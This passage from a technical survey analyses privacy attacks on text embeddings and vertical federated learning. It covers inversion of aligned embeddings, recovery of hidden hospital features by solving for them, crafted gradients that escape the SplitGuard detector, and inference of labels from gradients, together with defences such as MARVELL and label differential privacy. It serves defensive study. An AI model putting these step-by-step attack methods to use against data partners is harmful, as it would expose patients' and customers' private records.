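### Whether aligned embeddings can be read

A correct match in these tests doesn't give the attacker any text, because the evaluators had already computed the M₂ embedding of every secret text and were checking which was nearest. An attacker could do this only with a collection that contained the secret texts. *SHARD* (2026) demonstrates such an attack on embeddings protected by a secret rotation. After using known pairs to undo the rotation, the attacker could look up exact paragraphs whenever its reference collection overlapped the private one. In a hospital, this would expose standard leaflets and form letters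 but not a doctor's own notes.

For other texts, the attacker can try to infer attributes. Jha and colleagues embedded 2,673 disease descriptions with M₂ and listed the ten closest to each translated patient record. When the models were unrelated, the list included at least one of the patient's conditions 9% to 36% of the time, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. With the correct encoder, it would have done so 76% to 100% of the time. When the models were related, the attacker did better without translation.

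The test doesn't include a prior-only baseline. Many intensive care patients have high blood pressure, so an attacker that ignored the embeddings and always named the ten most common conditions might beat 36%. The scores show that some medical meaning survives translation, but they don't show that the attacker learned much about any one patient.

Jha and colleagues used ZSinvert to recover text, an attack that Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025). A language model writes a text one token at a time, and the attack keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. It then prompts the model for similar sentences and repeats the search. The only encoder it needs to query is the known one, M₂.

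A language model judged that reconstructions for the best pair of models leaked information about 80% of 50 corporate emails. It only had to decide whether each reconstruction revealed "any information" about the original, which is a very low bar. For an email saying that an expense report was ready for approval, the reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement. Showing the judge a reconstruction of a different email would have been a useful control, since many business emails concern the same few subjects.

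Topics are easier to recover than exact wording, even when the attacker has the right encoder. When Zhang and colleagues applied ZSinvert to untranslated email embeddings, the judge found leaks in 82% to 92% of cases. For the encoder with the most leaks, the F1 score for matching words was only 22 out of 100. An embedding's rough position is enough to reveal the subject, but exact wording depends on small differences in position, which translation errors can easily exceed.

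### Approximate embeddings as a protection

*Transform Before You Query* (He, Fei and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss of detail to protect search queries. Its system, STEER, is for a clinician searching a database whose provider also runs the embedding model, so the clinician would normally have to send the provider the query itself. The hospital and the provider first embed the same harmless texts with their own models. The hospital uses the results to fit a map φ from the embeddings of its local model L to those of the provider's model, then sends φ(L(q)) in place of each query q.

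Vec2text scored a ROUGE-L of 0.77 on ordinary embeddings from the provider's model and 0.13 to 0.24 on STEER's approximate embeddings. Search quality fell much less. With a neural network as the map, the share of relevant documents among the top 100 fell by no more than about 7 percentage points on any of five collections. Among the top five, which a busy clinician is more likely to read, it fell by 6 to 16 points. Random noise that gave about the same protection against vec2text reduced search quality more. On the largest collection, it cut the top-100 share from 91% to 64%, while STEER kept it between 83% and 85%.

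The topic of a query can still leak. For the query "where is fe best absorbed in the body", vec2text produced a muddled sentence about the absorption of iron. The provider can infer the topic without an attack, because it sees which documents it returns. If it returns ten papers on pancreatic cancer, the query is probably about that disease.

The evidence that STEER protects wording is also limited, because the vec2text model was trained on ordinary embeddings. A provider that suspected STEER could imitate it with popular local models and train an inverter on the resulting approximate embeddings of public text. He, Fei and colleagues argue that the provider has almost no chance of guessing the right local model and map. But it doesn't need to guess them if an inverter trained on several other pairs also works on the right one. They also argue that STEER should resist vec2vec to some extent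 because its embeddings don't come from any existing model. Vec2vec was designed for unknown models, so this argument is weak without a test.

Attackers can also adapt to noise added as a defense. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) considers an attacker who never sees a clean embedding and trains a denoiser together with the model that reconstructs the text.

### Secret geometry as access control

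The schemes that Nouyep and colleagues attacked with 200 to 400 known pairs were designed to keep users in one hospital department from finding another department's documents. Each department p has a secret rotation R_p, an extra block of coordinates called an anchor, or both. The anchors of different departments are at right angles. If M is the strength of the anchor, a query q and a document e from the same department have similarity

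(q·e + M²) / (1 + M²).

If the document belongs to another department r, the similarity is

(R_p q · R_r e) / (1 + M²).

The products q·e and R_p q · R_r e always lie between −1 and 1, so when M² is above 2, every document from the user's own department ranks above every document from other departments.

In a test with medical questions and answers divided among nine groups, an unprotected search returned at least one forbidden document for every query, and about 86% of all results were forbidden. With the secret transformations, the search returned no forbidden documents.

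A user with enough known pairs could bypass the separation by forging queries. Nouyep and colleagues assumed that the user could send vectors to the database without going through the hospital's server. Where each department had its own secret transformation, forging required 500 to 1,800 pairs, with longer embeddings requiring more. One scheme used the same rotation for all departments, so a user could learn it from 200 to 300 pairs from their own department and then needed only one pair from the target department. Nouyep and colleagues suggest having the server authenticate every query and changing the keys periodically.

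They did not test whether the host could recover the embeddings without any pairs, but mini-vec2vec suggests a way. The host can already sort the vectors by department, and a rotation preserves the similarities within each department, so mini-vec2vec should work as well on rotated embeddings as on the originals. The encoder in these schemes is public, so the host could use it to embed similar medical text and align each department's vectors to the result.

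This could be more dangerous than translation between two models. Both sets of embeddings would come from the same encoder and differ only by the rotation, so a host that estimated the rotation accurately would recover the fine detail that vec2text needs. Added noise would make the estimate less accurate, and the host would still need suitable reference text and probably tens of thousands of notes per department. Changing the keys more often, or giving each key to a smaller group, would leave the host fewer vectors to align for each key.

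## How the label-holding party in vertical federated learning infers others' features

In vertical federated learning (VFL), an insurer might train a fraud model with the hospital. The insurer is the active party because it holds the labels, and the hospital is the passive party. The insurer wants to infer the hospital's diagnosis codes, procedure codes and lengths of stay. It already has records on the same patients, whereas the host of a vector database has to look for reference text that resembles the hospital's notes.

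### What each insider sees

Yu and colleagues sort attacks on VFL by the stage of the model's life cycle, and the table below sorts the information that reaches each insider in the same way. Some systems include a coordinator that combines the parties' results. *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) describes the coordinator as a trusted third party, which could be a protected area of a processor.

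| Insider | Record matching | Training | Prediction | Already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active party | Which of its people the passive party also has | Each shared person's embedding in every round, unless a coordinator receives it instead | The confidence score for each class, and the embedding if there is no coordinator | The labels, its own features, and usually the names, types and ranges of the hidden features |
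| Passive party | Which of its people the active party also has | A gradient for each embedding it sends | Whose record the active party is asking about | Its own features and encoder |
| Coordinator | At least a row number for each shared person | Each party's partial results | Each party's partial result and the final scores | Nobody's features, unless it is also one of the parties |

Secure computation can hide the messages exchanged during training and prediction, but the active party still receives the scores, because it needs them to make decisions.

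With private set intersection, the usual way to match records, both parties learn which people are in both datasets. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) notes that membership inference does not arise in VFL, because every party already knows whose records are in the training data. Sharing that knowledge is harmless for the insurer and the hospital, since the claims already name the hospital. But if a bank trained a model with an HIV clinic, the bank would learn from the matching alone which of its customers were patients. It could also add other people's names to its list to find out whether they were patients, because ordinary private set intersection doesn't verify that the names belong to customers.

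Jiang and colleagues tested private set intersection as a defence and found that it did not prevent their attack, because the active party still knows which of its records each score belongs to.

The passive party can also attack, most often to infer the labels, but it may try to infer the active party's features as well. Liu et al. (2025), in *Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning*, reconstructed images with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.51 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on celebrity faces.

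### An insider's own records

The active party's own features are background knowledge that an outsider lacks. Someone who intercepted the hospital's embedding of the chest-pain patient might know only that hospital stays average five days. The insurer also knows that it paid $60,000 for her treatment, so even without the embedding it can guess that she had a long stay or major surgery.

A fair prior-only baseline for the insurer is therefore its best guess from its own records. Most published tests compare attacks with random guesses, which are much easier to beat.

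### Solving for the hidden features

Luo and colleagues showed that the active party can infer the passive party's features from the final scores, without seeing any embeddings. Their attacker follows the protocol and doesn't know how those features are distributed, but it has the whole trained model, including the weights on the passive party's features. Luo and colleagues consider this realistic because the active party needs the weights to check the model and explain its decisions. In split inference, this attacker would be called white-box.

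Their simplest attack is on *logistic regression*. This model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias to get a total z, and converts z into a confidence v = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the model gives a claim a 0.731 probability of fraud. The insurer can reverse the conversion:

z = ln(0.731 / 0.269) = 1.

The insurer's own feature contributes 1 to this score, and the bias is −1. The hospital has one feature, the patient's number of earlier admissions x, with a weight of 0.5. So

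1 − 1 + 0.5x = 1,

and x = 2. The insurer has recovered the hidden value exactly from one score.

Now suppose the hospital has a second feature, the number of procedures, with a weight of 0.25. The equation becomes

0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1,

which describes a line, and every point on the line fits the score equally well. Because both features are counts, the insurer can narrow the line down to three points: (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4). It can't tell which of them is right.

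A model with more classes provides more equations. Suppose it sorts claims into honest, exaggerated and invented. It computes a score zₖ for each class and converts the scores into confidences vₖ that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the confidences unchanged, so the insurer can't recover the scores themselves, but it can recover their differences:

ln vₖ − ln vₖ₊₁ = zₖ − zₖ₊₁.

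With three classes, the insurer gets two of these equations. If it subtracts its own contributions and is left with 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = −1, the only solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.

In general, c classes give c − 1 equations, enough to recover up to c − 1 hidden features exactly. Luo and colleagues confirmed this on four datasets. On one of them, a dataset of electric drive faults with 11 classes, the attack recovered ten hidden features with no error. A fraud model with two classes exposes only one feature this way. When there are more than c − 1 hidden features, the attack uses the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which was often much better than a random guess.

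Rounding the confidences to one decimal place made this attack perform worse than random guessing, but rounding to three places had little effect. Background knowledge can undo some of the protection. If the insurer in the first example received 0.7 instead of 0.731, it would calculate x = 1.69 and still guess 2, because admissions come in whole numbers.

### Decision trees and more complex models

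A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch until it reaches a class. The active party knows the thresholds, so it can rule out branches that contradict its own features and paths that end in a class other than the predicted one. Luo and colleagues call this a *path restriction attack*. It reveals a range for a hidden feature, not the exact value. In their example, a bank knows that a credit card applicant is 25 and has an income of 2,000. These facts leave two of the tree's five paths, and the predicted class leaves one. That path requires a deposit above 5,000 at another company, so the bank learns something about the applicant's deposit that it was not supposed to know.

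Neither method works well on neural networks or on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. If 40 of 100 trees vote for one class, there are about 10²⁸ possible sets of 40 trees. For these models, Luo and colleagues train a generator G that takes a person's known features xᵢ and some random numbers rᵢ, and outputs a guess at the hidden features. The attacker runs the guess through the joint model F and adjusts G until the results match the real confidences vᵢ:

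min (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ, G(xᵢ, rᵢ)), vᵢ) + Ω(G).

Here ℓ measures the mismatch, and Ω penalizes guesses that vary too widely. The attacker can't adjust G through a random forest directly, so it first trains a neural network to imitate the forest.

The parts of this attack were tested on a logistic regression model trained on bank marketing data, with 40% of the features hidden and all values scaled to between 0 and 1.

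| Attack | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.122 |
| Without the penalty on varied guesses | 0.147 |
| Without random numbers | 0.151 |
| Without the attacker's own features | 0.171 |
| Random guess | 0.246 |
| Without the generator | 0.286 |

Comparing the attack with random guessing makes it look stronger than it is. If the random guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would have reduced the error by exactly 1/12, to about 0.163. The full attack removes only a quarter of that.

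Luo and colleagues say the generator works by learning how the known and hidden features are related. It can't fully learn this from a two-class logistic regression, because each confidence score depends on only one weighted sum of the hidden features. More predictions would not show how that sum divides into admissions and procedures, so the generator's bias toward moderate values determines the rest. A neural network's scores depend on the hidden features in more complicated ways, which may be why the attack did better there than against logistic regression. The attack was also more accurate for hidden features that correlated strongly with the attacker's own, and rounding the scores barely affected it.

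### When the active party doesn't have the weights

Jiang and colleagues studied both the case in which the active party has the weights and the case in which it doesn't, which might happen if a hospital refuses to share its part of the model.

With the weights, their attack needs only one confidence score. It sets all the hidden features to zero, computes the confidence, and adjusts the features by gradient descent until the confidence matches the real score. On two datasets with 90% of the features hidden, its error was one-third to one-half that of the equation-solving attack. Luo and colleagues had found that a similar search did worse than random guessing (last row of the table). Starting at zero and taking small steps may have kept the later version from drifting to impossible values.

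An attacker that doesn't know the weights needs a few people whose hidden features it knows. Suppose the insurer doesn't know the weight of 0.5, but one of its employees tells it she has been admitted to the hospital four times. The insurer requests a prediction for her, subtracts its own contributions from the score and is left with 2, so the weight must be 2/4 = 0.5. For a logistic regression with d hidden features, the attacker needs about d such records. Each record is a form of known pair, with the final score as the output instead of the embedding.

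For a neural network, the attacker trains a substitute encoder on the known records. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this requires at least as many records as the number of unknown weights divided by the number of classes. In practice, a quarter of that number was enough to approach the results of an attacker with the real weights, which meant fewer than 10 records for logistic regression and fewer than 25 for neural networks.

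The networks in these tests had only two hidden layers of eight neurons each. By the same estimate, attacking a two-class network with 100,000 unknown weights would take 50,000 known records, or 12,500 if a quarter were again enough, and the insurer is unlikely to have that many cooperative employees.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the attacker could use made-up records. The passive party would have to hold those records too, so the attacker would need to plant them, for example by opening accounts at an online shop. Being able to plant records amounts to query access. Planting fake patients in a hospital would be much harder.

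Returning only the predicted class, without the confidence, clearly weakened the attack without reducing accuracy. Training the model with differential privacy didn't offer a good compromise, because it protects the training records, while the attack targets the record being scored.

### Inferring features without a score

*Privacy Against Agnostic Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Varasteh, 2023) introduces the *agnostic inference attack*, which does not need the joint model's score for the target. The active party trains its own model on its features and labels, uses it to estimate that score, and solves the equations as before, which still requires the passive party's weights. It can therefore also target training records and people for whom it never requested a prediction.

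Suppose the insurer's own model gives the chest-pain patient's claim a score of 1.2. In the joint model, the insurer's feature and the bias contribute 1 − 1 = 0, so the hospital's feature should contribute about 1.2. That feature has a weight of 0.5, so the insurer would estimate about 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4 earlier admissions.

This estimate is an average for patients with similar insurance records, so two patients with identical records would get the same estimate even if one had never been in hospital and the other had been admitted ten times. The attack reveals nothing about a patient beyond what her insurance record predicts, but the hospital's weights help the insurer make that prediction.

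When there are more hidden features than equations, Varasteh scales the features from 0 to 1 and chooses the solution closest to the point where every feature is 0.5. For 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 0.5, that solution is (0.7, 0.6), while the solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.8, 0.4). Starting from 0.5 is safer than starting from 0 because 0.5 has the smallest possible worst-case error as a guess for a value between 0 and 1.

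On three of the five datasets, the attack did almost as well as one that used the real scores. Two of those three have only two classes, so a real score gives a single equation for what may be many unknowns. The estimated score may have done well partly because the real one was little help. The attack failed on handwritten digits until Varasteh improved the active party's model with 100 real scores from earlier predictions. It was also ineffective on a dataset with uncorrelated features.

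Earlier class labels also improved the attacker's model, though only slightly, so a hospital that shares its weights is not fully protected even if it returns no confidence scores. Varasteh proposes giving the active party distorted weights instead. In one case the most protective distortion is to reverse the sign of every weight, which the insurer could undo if it guessed this. Distorted weights also make it harder for the insurer to explain accurately to a customer why it flagged her claim.

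### Reading the embeddings

Embeddings give an active party more information than a few confidence scores do. *HFIA* (Dong, Zhou et al., 2025) describes an attack in which the party running the server infers sensitive features before training has finished. The attack uses an auxiliary dataset smaller than 1% of the total data and reaches up to 99% accuracy. If the auxiliary records belong to shared patients, the server also receives those patients' embeddings and so has known pairs of features and embeddings.

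For rare conditions, 99% accuracy may be no better than the prior-only baseline. HFIA's defence results use macro AUC, a better measure on which guessing scores 50%. In this defence, the hospital imitates the attack with its own substitute models and adds noise designed to mislead the attack. The defence cut the attack's macro AUC by more than 20%, to about 60%, while performance on the main task fell by less than 5%.

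*UIFV* (2024), short for Unified InverNet Framework in VFL, also aims to reconstruct features without access to the passive party's model. It argues that earlier attacks required conditions that are hard to meet in VFL. *ProVFL* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to infer facts about the other party's whole dataset, which could include the share of a hospital's patients who have diabetes. Such an attack could harm the hospital or a group of patients without identifying anyone.

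### Crafted gradients that look honest

A malicious active party can return crafted gradients, as in feature-space hijacking, but SplitGuard can detect that attack because it ignores the labels. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *URVFL*, found that adding the normal classification loss to the malicious one was not enough to fool SplitGuard, so they built the labels into the attack itself:

1. The insurer collects complete records of other people, with labels and both parties' features.
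2. It trains an encoder for the hospital's features, an encoder for its own, and a decoder that reconstructs the hospital's features from both embeddings.
3. It trains a discriminator D to identify both the label of an embedding and its source. With two labels there are four answers: honest or fraudulent, and from the insurer's encoder or the hospital's.
4. During VFL training, it sends the hospital the gradient of CrossEntropy(y⁺, D(v)), where y⁺ means "the correct label, from the insurer's encoder".
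5. Once the hospital's encoder resembles its own, it applies the decoder to the hospital's embeddings.

Step 4 pushes a fraudulent claim's embedding towards those of other fraudulent claims, so the gradients depend on the labels, as they do in honest training.

None of the attacks in the table below requires ordinary queries to the hospital's encoder, although planted records would serve the same purpose as queries. An attacker who has the encoder's parameters can run their own copy, so Luo and colleagues' generator doesn't need to query the hospital, although Yao and colleagues classify it as needing queries.

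| Attack | Passive party's parameters | Known pairs | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, equations and trees | Yes | No | One prediction |
| Luo and colleagues, generator | Yes | No | Many predictions |
| Jiang and colleagues, direct search | Yes | No | One score |
| Jiang and colleagues, substitute encoder | No | Yes, with scores | The target's score |
| Varasteh | Yes | No | Labels for training its own model |
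| Dong and colleagues (HFIA) | No | If the auxiliary records are of shared people | Embeddings |
| Yao and colleagues (URVFL) | No | No | Embeddings, complete records of other people, control of the gradients |

Yao and colleagues compared URVFL with earlier attacks. Each party held half the features, and the attacker also had a set of complete records one-tenth the size of the training set. The Credit dataset contains customers' financial data, with each feature rescaled to a variance of 1. The image pixels run from −1 to 1, so the errors are four times as large as they would be on a scale from 0 to 1. The bottom row gives the estimated error for an attacker who always guesses the average value, or plain grey for CIFAR-10.

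| Attack | Malicious? | Credit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with SplitGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, generator | No | 1.18 | 0.55 | 0.33 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, substitute | No | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.26 | – |
| PCAT | No | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.38 | – |
| SDAR | No | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.31 | – |
| Feature-space hijacking | Yes | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| URVFL | Yes | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
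| Average guess | – | about 1 | about 0.27 | about 0.26 | – |

On CIFAR-10, only the malicious attacks did clearly better than guessing a grey square. The two attacks designed for confidence scores did poorly throughout, though other researchers had adapted them to a setting they were not designed for. On a fourth dataset, of network traffic from connected devices, URVFL had one of the lowest errors, but its error of 1.38 was higher than the roughly 1 expected from guessing the average.

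SplitGuard stopped feature-space hijacking early, but neither it nor Gradient Scrutinizer flagged URVFL. Both detectors need labels, because SplitGuard submits false ones and Gradient Scrutinizer compares the gradients of records with the same label and with different labels. A passive party in VFL has no labels, so the hospital could not run either test without the insurer's help. Gradient Scrutinizer also did not work on the Credit data. Yao and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven labels, which were 77% of one kind and 23% of the other, and fraud labels are usually even more uneven.

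URVFL's accuracy depends on the attacker's encoder and practice images. When the encoder had no convolutional layers, the reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.03 to 0.25, about the same as guessing a grey square. When the practice images came from a different collection, the error was 0.17 to 0.19.

The attacker's own features also helped. In a test on the Credit data that targeted a fixed 30% of the features, the error fell from 0.83 when the attacker had none of the other features to 0.52 when it had all of them. But an attacker with complete records of other people could train a model to predict the hidden features directly from its own, without any embeddings. Yao and colleagues don't report how accurate such a model would be, so some or all of the improvement may have come from data the attacker already had.

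## How feature-holding parties in vertical federated learning infer the labels

The hospital, the passive party in the fraud model, can attack the insurer too, using the gradients it receives or its own trained encoder to infer which claims were fraudulent. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a media platform that trains a model with an advertiser. The platform knows what each user watched, and the advertiser knows who bought the product. In other partnerships, the labels show who defaulted on a loan or who has cancer.

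### The direction and length of a gradient

Let the label y be 1 for a fraudulent claim and 0 for an honest one. The insurer's top model h turns the embedding v into a score and converts the score into a probability of fraud, p. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p − y. By the chain rule, the hospital receives

∂ℓ/∂v = (p − y) ∇h(v),

where ∇h(v) is the gradient of the score. Because p lies between 0 and 1, the factor p − y is positive for every honest claim and negative for every fraudulent one.

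Suppose the top model multiplies the embedding by the weights (2, 1) and gives two claims, one honest and one fraudulent, the same 0.1 probability of fraud. The honest claim's gradient is 0.1 × (2, 1) = (0.2, 0.1). The fraudulent claim's gradient is −0.9 × (2, 1) = (−1.8, −0.9), which points in the opposite direction and is nine times as long.

The hospital doesn't know the weights, so it can't tell at first which gradient direction corresponds to fraud. But the gradients fall into two opposite groups, and if fraud is rare, the smaller group contains the fraudulent claims. In a deeper top model, ∇h(v) varies from record to record. On Criteo, a large collection of online advertising records, Li and colleagues found that any two of these vectors still formed an acute angle, so an attacker could tell from the angle between two gradients whether their labels matched.

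Gradient length reveals the label because a model is usually less sure about the rarer class. Before training, p may be near 0.5 for every claim, so the hospital can infer little from the lengths. Once the model has learned that a tenth of claims are fraudulent, |p − y| is around 0.1 for a typical honest claim and 0.9 for a typical fraudulent one, and this gap lasts throughout training.

Li and colleagues scored both attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random positive record above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. On Criteo, the length attack scored above 0.9 and the direction attack scored 1 at the training steps they plotted, although for the direction attack they gave the attacker the gradient of one known positive record in each batch. Both attacks scored close to 1 on a skin cancer image dataset.

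Some VFL systems have no top model, and the insurer adds up the parties' scores for each class. The gradient then has one entry per class: pₖ − 1 for the true class and pₖ for every other class, so only the true class has a negative entry. *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used this to recover every training label in six datasets.

Encrypting the gradient for each record may not protect the labels. The hospital still needs the batch-averaged gradient for its own weights, and the only unknowns in that gradient are the factors ∂ℓ/∂vᵢ. An encoder with thousands of weights gives the hospital thousands of equations for these factors. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) reports high label-inference accuracy for an attacker that sees only batch-averaged gradients.

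### Fitting a substitute top model

With many classes and a deep top model, the gradients no longer fall into two opposite groups. In 2023, Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *ExPLoit*, treated the labels as unknowns to fit. The hospital saves the embedding vᵢ and gradient gᵢ of every record from one pass through the training data, and then works offline:

1. It creates a substitute top model h′ with random weights and a substitute label y′ᵢ for each record, written as one probability per class.
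2. It runs vᵢ through h′, which gives a prediction p′ᵢ, and computes the gradient g′ᵢ that the insurer would have returned if h′ and y′ᵢ were the real ones.
3. It adjusts h′ and all the substitute labels to minimise

mean ‖gᵢ − g′ᵢ‖ + λ₁ mean H(y′ᵢ, p′ᵢ) / H(P) + λ₂ KL(P ‖ P′).

The first term is low when the substitute gradients match the real ones. The second uses the cross-entropy H(y′ᵢ, p′ᵢ), which is low when each substitute label is nearly certain and h′ predicts it. Dividing by H(P), the entropy of the known label frequencies P, keeps this term comparable across tasks. The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much P and the substitute label frequencies P′ differ.

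These results come from the last training pass, with a top model of two fully connected layers.

| Dataset | Classes | ExPLoit | Without the label frequency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 10 | over 99% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | over 99% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.4% | 60.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 80.6% | 23.6% |
| Criteo | 2 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

About 90% of the Criteo labels are "no purchase", so always guessing "no purchase" would be right about 90% of the time. The CIFAR-100 result is much stronger evidence of a leak, because the joint model classified fewer than 30% of new images correctly at that stage. A model of that quality could not have predicted 94% of the labels from the images.

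ExPLoit groups records by class but doesn't identify which label each group has, and these scores assume that the attacker matches every group to the right label. Label frequencies may be enough to do this if the classes differ in size. If the classes are equally common, the attacker needs one labelled record per class, or 100 for CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell to 65.7% when the label owner's part of the network included convolutional layers, which the substitute lacked.

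### Completing the model with a few labels

After training, the hospital has an encoder that the insurer's gradients have tuned to the task. Fu and colleagues' *model completion* attack adds an untrained classifier to this encoder and trains the whole network on a few labelled records, whose labels a company could get by asking its employees. The attack also trains on the network's own guesses for unlabelled records (semi-supervised learning), which reduces the number of labels it needs. It needs no saved gradients, and it works on people who joined after training.

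The breast tissue figures in the table are F1 scores out of 100, and the others are accuracies. Each image or text was split between the parties, so the attacker held only part of it.

| Dataset | Labels known | Attack, training records | Attack, new records | Joint model, new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 80.2 | 63.0 | 82.8 |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 40 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 73.7 |
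| Yahoo Answers (text) | 100 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| Criteo | 100 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Breast tissue images | 70 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 83.4 |

Comparing the attack's performance on training records and new ones helps to show what leaked. On CIFAR-10 the attack scored 17 points higher on training images than on new ones, probably because the encoder had partly memorised the training labels. On Yahoo Answers and Criteo the scores were almost the same, so the attacker had learned to predict labels from its features, which is valuable to a competitor, but had learned little about the particular labels in the training set.

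A malicious passive party can infer labels slightly more accurately by enlarging its own weight updates, which makes the top model rely more on its embeddings. On the CINIC-10 training images, this raised the attack's accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2% and left the joint model about as accurate as before.

Model completion is less accurate when there are many classes. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests, with four labelled images per class, it recovered 61.3% of CIFAR-10 labels but 15.3% of CIFAR-100 labels.

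### Labels visible in the embeddings

If training has pulled fraudulent and honest claims apart, the hospital may be able to separate them without any gradients or labelled examples. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, compute the average μ of a batch of embeddings and the direction u along which they vary most, then score each record by

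s = |(f(x) − μ) · u|.

The feature-holding parties split the scores into two clusters and assign the rarer label to the smaller cluster. On Criteo, this method reached an AUC of about 0.78.

The joint model's AUC on new records was also about 0.78, and the attack did not beat it in any test. The embeddings therefore gave the attacker roughly the joint model's predictions. If the model wrongly flags an honest patient's claim as suspicious, this attack will usually make the same mistake, whereas an attack that uses the gradient's direction would find the true label.

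### What the passive party's features would give alone

The hospital could try to guess the labels without joining the training. Fu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by running model completion with an untrained encoder. With ten labelled images, this reached 11.6% accuracy on the training set, compared with 65.5% for the encoder from VFL. With 320 labelled images, the accuracies were 32.9% and 85.4%.

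However, an untrained network is a weak baseline, because an attacker can first learn the structure of its images without labels. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a clustering method that sorts CIFAR-10 into its ten classes with 79% accuracy without using labels. Although that method used whole images and Fu and colleagues' attacker had only half of each image, the result suggests that the features could account for much of the 80.2%.

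In the Label Enumeration Attack (LEA), the attacker clusters its own records and tries different ways of assigning labels to the clusters. For each assignment, it computes the gradient that the first round of training would produce, and it keeps the assignment whose gradient is closest in direction to the real one. With ten classes, there are 3,628,800 possible assignments, but a shortcut that settles two classes at a time reduces the number of trial models to 190.

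On MNIST, the clusters were 88.7% accurate, and the full attack reached 94.0% without a top model and 82.8% with one. There are 3,628,800 ways to match the ten digits to the ten clusters, and choosing one takes 22 bits. The gradients therefore contributed at most 22 bits about tens of thousands of labels, and the rest came from the features. With a top model, LEA also requires the insurer's initial weights to be positive, which ordinary random initialization would not ensure. On a set of credit records, LEA reached up to 94% accuracy, but about ten in eleven borrowers had the same label, so always guessing that label would reach about 91%.

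| Background knowledge | Attack | What else it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | Jiang and colleagues (LEA) | Own features, first-round gradient | 83% to 94% on MNIST |
| Which label is rarer | Sun and colleagues | Embeddings | AUC 0.78 on Criteo |
| Which label is rarer | Li and colleagues | A gradient for each record | AUC above 0.9 on Criteo |
| Label frequencies | Kariyappa and Qureshi (ExPLoit) | Embeddings, a gradient for each record | 94% on CIFAR-100 |
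| A few labels | Fu and colleagues | The trained encoder | 80% on CIFAR-10 |
| Many labels | Ordinary supervised training | Own features | Above model completion in tests on Criteo |

An attacker that knows only which label is rarer can infer the labels almost perfectly if it receives a separate gradient for each record. Attackers with more background knowledge are therefore not always more accurate.

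In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks through the encoder succeed only where the labels match natural groups in the features. They report that the score for model completion fell from 93.9% to 18.7% when they kept the same images but changed the labels, for example to whether an MNIST digit was odd or even.

Most of that fall comes from the scoring, which adjusts for easier guessing by dividing the accuracy by the new guessing rate and multiplying by the old one. A perfect attack on odd and even digits would therefore score only 20%, and a score of 18.7% corresponds to 93% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, merging the ten classes into five lowered the score from 29.6% to 23.5%, but the actual accuracy rose to 47%. The attack's advantage, as measured in the guessing game, rose from 0.22 to 0.34.

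Some attacks did fail. On photographs of house numbers, a clustering attack's accuracy fell from twice that of random guessing to slightly below it. The natural grouping of the features clearly affects that attack, but the MNIST results don't support the broader claim that model completion fails without that grouping.

### Noise, flipped labels and the choice of cut

The insurer can add noise to the gradients before returning them. Noise of equal strength in every direction works badly, because the two classes differ mainly along one line. On the skin cancer images, the direction attack still scored above 0.9 after Li and colleagues had added a great deal of it. Their own method, MARVELL, chooses separate noise for each class and concentrates it along that line. It minimises the sum ε of the KL divergences between the two classes' noisy gradients, measured in both directions, for a fixed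 amount of noise. If ε is below 4, no attack on a single gradient can have an AUC above

1/2 + √ε/2 − ε/8.

An ε of 0.04 limits the AUC to 0.595. In practice, MARVELL computes the noise by assuming the gradients are normally distributed. At a high noise setting, it reduced the AUC of both attacks on the skin cancer images to about 0.5.

But the hospital sees a new gradient for the same claim in every pass through the data. KL divergences add up over independent observations, so a hundred such gradients could bring ε to 4. At that value the limit is 1, which guarantees no protection. Li and colleagues leave attacks that combine gradients from several passes as an open question.

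Sun and colleagues also found that their attack on the embeddings still scored about 0.75 with MARVELL in place. MARVELL's noise hides the label in each gradient, but the gradients still train the encoder to separate the classes. Fu and colleagues likewise found that noise, compression and rounding stopped model completion attacks only when they badly damaged the joint model.

*Label differential privacy* changes the labels before training. In the usual version, the insurer keeps each true label with probability

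e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1),

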